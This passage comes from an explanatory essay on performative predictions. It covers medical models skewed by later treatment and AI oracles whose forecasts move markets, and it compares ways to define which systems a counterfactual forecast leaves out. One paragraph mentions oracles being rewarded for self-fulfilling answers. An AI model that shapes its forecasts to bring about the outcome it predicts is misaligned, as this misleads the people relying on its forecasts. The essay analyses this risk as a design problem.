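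Real models often predict outcomes under different conditions from those that matter for the decision. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that the developers of QRISK3, a later version, ignored statins that people began taking during the study. A patient may therefore appear to be low-risk because similar patients later took the drug that the doctor is now deciding whether to prescribe. They also cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on ECMO. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, although the main stated aim of 11 was to help decide who should receive it.

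The same approach would give the price question several legitimate answers. A laboratory budgeting for chips should keep all the oracles and analysts in the predicted world. Someone studying how much oracles have changed the market should remove the oracles and keep the analysts. Developers who want to avoid rewarding self-fulfilling answers should remove every system likely to copy or predict their oracle's answer, even if the result is less informative.

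Some purposes don't need a boundary, because a separate prediction for each possible action is enough, as with the earlier predictions for treated and untreated patients. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls the target of such a prediction "forecast-invariant" if the forecast has no further effect on it once the action is fixed. This condition fits a hospital better than a bank run, where the forecast itself can prompt withdrawals.

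If the boundary can vary, whoever chooses it has a lot of power. They can find a purpose that justifies an index of 93.75 if they want a high figure, or 50 if they want a low one. Requiring people to state the purpose before they see any answers would limit this, much as Heitzig's oracle follows a rule fixed in advance. It wouldn't stop readers from using an answer for another purpose, as doctors hoped to do with the pneumonia model's forecasts.

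### A list of named systems

The simplest boundary is a list of named AI models, forecasting services and trading programs. Someone could then ask an oracle about a world without the systems on the list. Nobody would have to judge how capable or influential a system is, and an outsider could easily check whether it was listed. Two laboratories could agree on the same list, so that their oracles would at least describe the same world.

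A list can stay complete only briefly. It would miss later versions of the models on it and any service that used one of them under a different name. Regular updates would help with questions about the present, but a question about prices in 2030 also depends on systems that nobody has built yet.

Replacement is a bigger problem for the list than age. As in the earlier price model, a single oracle left off the list could take over the influence of all the others. People in the imagined world would have good reason to look for oracles the list omits, and companies to build them. Adding "and anything similar" would cover the replacements, but someone would then have to say what counts as similar.
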